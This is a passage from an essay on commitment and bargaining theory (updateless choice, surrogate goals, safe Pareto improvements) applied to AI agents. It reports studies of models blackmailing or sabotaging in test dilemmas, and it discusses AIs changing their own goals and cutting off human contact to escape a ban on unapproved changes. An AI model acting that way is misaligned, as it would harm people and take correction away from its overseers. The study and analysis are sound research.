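An ordinary updateless AI fills the universe with rainbows even after it finds out that people value puppies, because that policy had the highest average value. Demski's alternative treats the two possibilities as parties to a bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an AI that updated on the evidence, which is 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. The AI then looks for a policy that improves on this for both, so it can't ignore either one completely.

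Demski admits that the method fails if two possible sets of values are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no policy benefits both, and the method gives the AI no reason to choose improvements that would benefit everyone else. A commenter objected that if people care equally about both cases, always making rainbows is correct, since rainbows are worth more. Demski answered that he wanted to protect people's true values, whatever those turned out to be, not just their best estimate.

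These proposals have not settled the matter. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* treats updateless choice as an extreme case in which consistency over time conflicts with learning. LessWrong's summary page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists only three essays, two of them by Demski.

### What unchanged values make possible

A closed-minded updateless state and a state that has come to want retaliation will both launch after an attack, and their victims could not tell them apart. The updateless state would still judge the launch a disaster, but that judgement can change what it does only if its policy allows it to.

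An updateless state's values still affect what it does outside the situations its policy was meant for. It wants only to reduce harm, so unlike a state altered to want retaliation for its own sake, it will sign any treaty that makes attacks less likely and less destructive overall. If an outsider tries to stop a launch, the altered state will resist whenever it can, while the updateless state will resist only if being known to resist would have helped to deter the attack.

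An open-minded policy also lets the state consult its original values in a case it never imagined. But those values may themselves favour giving up this freedom. Macé and colleagues list three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to close its mind. Staying open may take too much computation. The agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Or others may treat it better if its policy is fixed, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to predict. This last reason could easily apply to a state trying to deter a rival. Once it had closed its mind, the state would follow its policy even in cases for which it would have made an exception had it foreseen them.

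## What follows for AI agents whose circumstances change?

A government that wants to commit to a policy needs laws and officers who will obey them. A developer can commit an AI agent to a policy by editing its instructions, or try to change its goals by retraining it. The developer can then run thousands of copies of the agent, or pass its work to a successor with different goals. Advanced agents might one day do the same for themselves.

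These abilities make both kinds of commitment easier, but they also spread mistakes. In the break-even example, changing goals was the better choice only for an agent that would last less than 17.5 years in total. Software can run for as long as someone pays for the computing, and its owner may start new copies, all with the same outdated goal, after the danger that prompted the change has passed. Copying also offers a safeguard that a state lacks. Before changing its goal, an agent could make an unaltered copy of itself with the power to switch off the altered version, provided it could stop the altered version from taking that power away.

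Someone who has all of an AI model's code still can't simply read off its goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore reveal less about why it acts. Lindsey's team is working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly, but for now AI agents are at best partly transparent.

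### A goal for others to threaten

One proposal is to change an AI agent's goals so that threats do less harm. The agent adopts a new "surrogate" goal, or gives one to its successor, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. The surrogate goal is unimportant by the agent's original values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

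Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the standard example. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She gives herself a strong new desire that nobody ever make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay and lose as much as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

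In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version, the successor cares slightly more about the new goal than about the old one, which gives threateners a small reason to target the new goal instead.

A retaliatory goal does its damage when the threat it backs fails, whereas a surrogate goal is designed so that a failed negotiation does almost no damage by the agent's original values. After adopting the surrogate goal, Alice would not consider the damage small, because her new values treat the sphere as at least as bad as her own death.

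### When a surrogate goal goes wrong

Suppose, with invented figures, that by Alice's original values paying Bob is a loss of 20 and dying is a loss of 100. Suppose also that Bob always carries out his threat if she refuses.

| Situation | Chance that Alice pays | Her average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 80% | 36 |
| Bob threatens the surrogate | 80% | 16 |
| Bob threatens the surrogate, which Alice values too highly | 90% | 18 |
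| Bob ignores the surrogate | 80% | 36 |
| Bob ignores the surrogate, and Alice has resolved to resist death threats | 40% | 68 |

If no threats ever come, Alice loses very little, because platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur. A more common surrogate could be expensive, since an AI that hated to see money burned might spend its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. Even a rare surrogate could become common later, for instance if a new industry needed platinum spheres. Baumann therefore prefers a dormant version, in which the new desire switches on only when someone makes a threat. But the agent then needs a reliable way to recognise threats, and he thinks it is quite difficult to tell them apart from offers of trade.

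Unlike most final goals, a surrogate goal gives its owner a reason to get rid of it, because it attracts threats. Alice might delete it, or protect it by adopting yet another surrogate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought this instability ruined the idea. Baumann answers that Alice could also come to care about keeping her new values. That would make the surrogate stable, but she would then keep it after the threats had ended. He adds that ruling out all further goal changes might be a mistake, since there may be undiscovered good reasons to change.

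Alice has a reason to value the surrogate a little too highly. Baumann points out in a later essay, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that Bob may know things about his own costs that Alice does not. She may think the sphere is the better target for him when he still sees killing her as the better threat. Putting extra weight on the surrogate makes up for such errors, but it weakens her bargaining position. In the table, the extra weight raises her loss only from 16 to 18, but if it also made threats twice as common, she would lose as much as she did without a surrogate.

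The right weight can also change over time. Spheres would become easier to threaten if mining got cheaper, and harder to threaten if there were a shortage of platinum. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original goal.

Bob may not believe that Alice has changed. He would then threaten her life, and she would respond as she did before, because she still wants to live. Or he might threaten both goals at once to put more pressure on her. Baumann's remedy is to have Alice regard bigger spheres as worse, so that Bob can raise the stakes without threatening her life.

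Convincing Bob of Alice's new desire is difficult because people usually work out what others want from what they do. An agent that spends nothing on preventing spheres gives no sign that it minds them, but spending on prevention wastes resources. After the change, Alice also has a reason to keep her new desire secret. Developers could avoid some of these problems by building the surrogate into an AI from the start and letting everyone see it.

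The last row of the table shows the worst outcome. To steer Bob towards threatening the sphere instead of her life, Alice might resolve to resist death threats more stubbornly than before. If Bob hasn't heard about any of this, he still threatens to kill her, and she is now more likely to refuse and die. This full misfire comes from her added resolve, not from the surrogate goal.

### Conceding without caring

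The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can deflect threats without any broad change in what it wants. It can instead adopt a policy of giving in to threats against the surrogate exactly as often as it would give in to comparable threats against its real goals. The Center calls such a policy concession-equivalent. For equally credible threats that make the same demand, the policy requires:

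P(concede | surrogate threat that would cost the threatener c) = P(concede | real threat that would cost the threatener r × c)

The ratio r is slightly above 1. If r is 1.1, the agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $110 on advertisements attacking its owner. Threatening to burn money gives the threatener the same chance of success for $10 less, so the threatener prefers that threat.

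A conditional policy has few drawbacks when circumstances change. If threats stop, the agent has no leftover desire that could affect its other decisions, and it can use its original values to judge whether it still needs the policy.

The difficulty comes when a threat arrives, because the agent knows that refusing would harm nothing it cares about. Paying someone not to burn their own money is much like drinking the toxin after the million dollars has arrived. Baumann notes that an updateless agent would pay if that was the best policy, without needing to modify itself. But a threatener who doubted that the agent would pay would go back to threatening the real goal.

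A changed goal may be easier to verify than a conditional policy. The Center is investigating whether an owner could give an AI a surrogate goal and delegate all the bargaining to it. Others would then only have to check that the goal had changed, not how the AI would have bargained in other circumstances. The order of events may also matter, because an owner who decides what to demand after learning that any threats will target the surrogate goal has little to lose and may demand too much. If the AI with the surrogate goal sets the demands instead, it has a stake in the threats that follow.

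### Making everyone better off

Both a surrogate goal and a concession-equivalent policy are approximate examples of a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, introduced the term for cases where people cannot or will not estimate how their representatives will behave. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines it more generally as a transformation of strategies, so a safe Pareto improvement need not involve anyone's goals.

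Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken. Two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting, and bind themselves in advance to what will follow from each pair of answers:

| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
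| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and have no new reason to be bolder. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. The other improvements come from an extra move that one player would never normally make. It gives the opponent 8 and the player who makes it nothing, and the opponent then hands over part of the 8.

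The players don't have to agree on who would have backed down, so a wrong guess about that cannot make the agreement misfire, but a mistake about the payoffs could. If the extra move turned out to produce 6 instead of 8, a player who had promised to hand over 3 would keep only 3, instead of the 5 they would have received in ordinary chicken.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes a version that would prevent the use of a doomsday device. Two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 per cent share for its values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off the device if refused. Each can keep its demand but add a clause saying that, if talks fail and the other has a similar clause, they will fight for control without the device. Neither has to lower its demand, but the clause works only if neither raises its demand because of it.

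All this depends on the promises being believable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise never to take a certain action. Two AIs that could not read each other's goals might still be able to rely on such promises.

### Teaching a language model to mind burned money

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive surrogate. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers sampled each model's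 answer 20 times per scenario to see how often it gave in.

They compared four methods. The first was a simple prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. In the third, the model works in separate steps: it decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as a normal one, and then answers the rewritten text without seeing the original. The fourth added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

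The researchers separated the steps partly because a model might be less likely to give in if it had information that no real harm would follow. This is the weakness of a concession-equivalent policy. Their solution resembles that of Parfit's hypnotists, who make people forget why they hold a useful belief.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both matched the models' normal responses far better than the simple prompt did. They differed more in their side effects. The researchers tested these on 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat:

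| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuned model, also given the simple prompt | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The three-step method is the closest of these to a conditional policy, because it intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat. Its smaller side effects are consistent with the Center's argument for avoiding a broad change in preferences. But the evidence is limited. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and their other models are also several generations old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it cannot show whether a real threatener would switch to burning money.

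### Do trained dispositions carry over?

An agent can't rely on a commitment that holds only in situations like the ones it trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines this problem using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement from a set of conversations about a twenty-eighth of the size, in which the model advised people facing their own dilemmas.

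Training on close copies of a blackmail test did little to improve behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later training, but that training also aimed at harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a disposition would survive training that pushed against it.

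Seven months later, Lindsey was less optimistic, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. Agents can also drift from their goals without further training. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether language-model agents keep to an assigned goal when they meet competing ones. The best agent did so for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but every model drifted to some degree.

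Developers chose the training in these experiments, and no model decided to change its own goals to influence a rival, so the results are not examples of strategic self-modification. They do suggest that it is difficult to install a disposition with the right scope. A surrogate goal has to apply to threats that nobody foresaw without also applying to situations that involve no threat, such as banknotes burning in an art gallery.

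### Should developers forbid AIs to change their values?

A developer worried about these problems might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. The ban would prevent the AI from adopting a retaliatory goal that outlasts its purpose, and from drifting away from its original values through a series of changes that each seem sensible. Either change could be hard to undo.

The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that the ban on AIs changing their values without human approval has a purpose, but thinks a strict version could backfire. In its example, a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI has nobody to ask for approval, so it can never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one would be in dealing with other AIs. The Center proposes an exception that would let an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot consult humans, and believes this would add very little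 risk of misalignment.

That may be too confident. A release clause should not depend on something the agent can bring about, and an AI could cut off contact with humans on purpose. The exception also relies on the AI to recognise a genuine surrogate goal, and the Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

A developer could get much of the benefit without the exception by approving a concession-equivalent policy in advance. The AI's values would stay the same, and people could test the policy while they could still correct it. The policy would not help against an opponent that trusted only a changed goal, or against a kind of threat it did not cover. Those cases seem rare enough that a ban combined with an approved policy is probably the better choice for now.

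### Binding agreements about an unknown future

Keeping one's options open can mean missing an agreement that is possible only while both sides are ignorant. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI speeds up its own development.

In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining decisive power over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values resources by their logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units:

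½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100

An agreement to share would give each side 5,000. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, waiting for information was valuable because the landowner could use it, but here waiting would prevent an agreement, because the winner has no reason to sign once it is clear who will win.

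The side that pulled ahead would also have a strong reason to break its word. Forethought suggests that each country could hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliating no longer made sense. It compares these systems to Dead Hand, except that they could match their response to the size of the breach. Each country would still have to verify what the other's system would do.

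An agreement could instead cover only the next 20 years or so and commit the parties to negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a country that had grown stronger by the time of the new negotiation could insist on better terms, and both countries might race for advantage as the date approached.

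The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. Forethought proposes safeguards such as limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future resources, and cancelling badly conceived deals.

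A party could cancel a deal only if someone had seriously misjudged it given what they could have known at the time. A country that agreed to share and then turned out to be the stronger might regret the deal, but it would have no grounds for cancelling it. Unlike Gauthier's 1994 test, this one distinguishes a mistaken commitment from a sound gamble that turned out badly. The parties could name a future AI model as the judge, although the stronger side would have good reason to try to influence it.

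Forethought concludes that allowing some early deals, with safeguards, would be much better than allowing none. It considers power-sharing between major countries the most promising kind of deal and the hardest to achieve.

Such a safeguard also limits what goals the enforcing AIs can have. An AI that wanted the agreed division of resources for its own sake would resist a ruling that cancelled the deal. The designers would have to make the enforcing AIs aim to carry out the whole agreement, including the clause that allows it to be cancelled.
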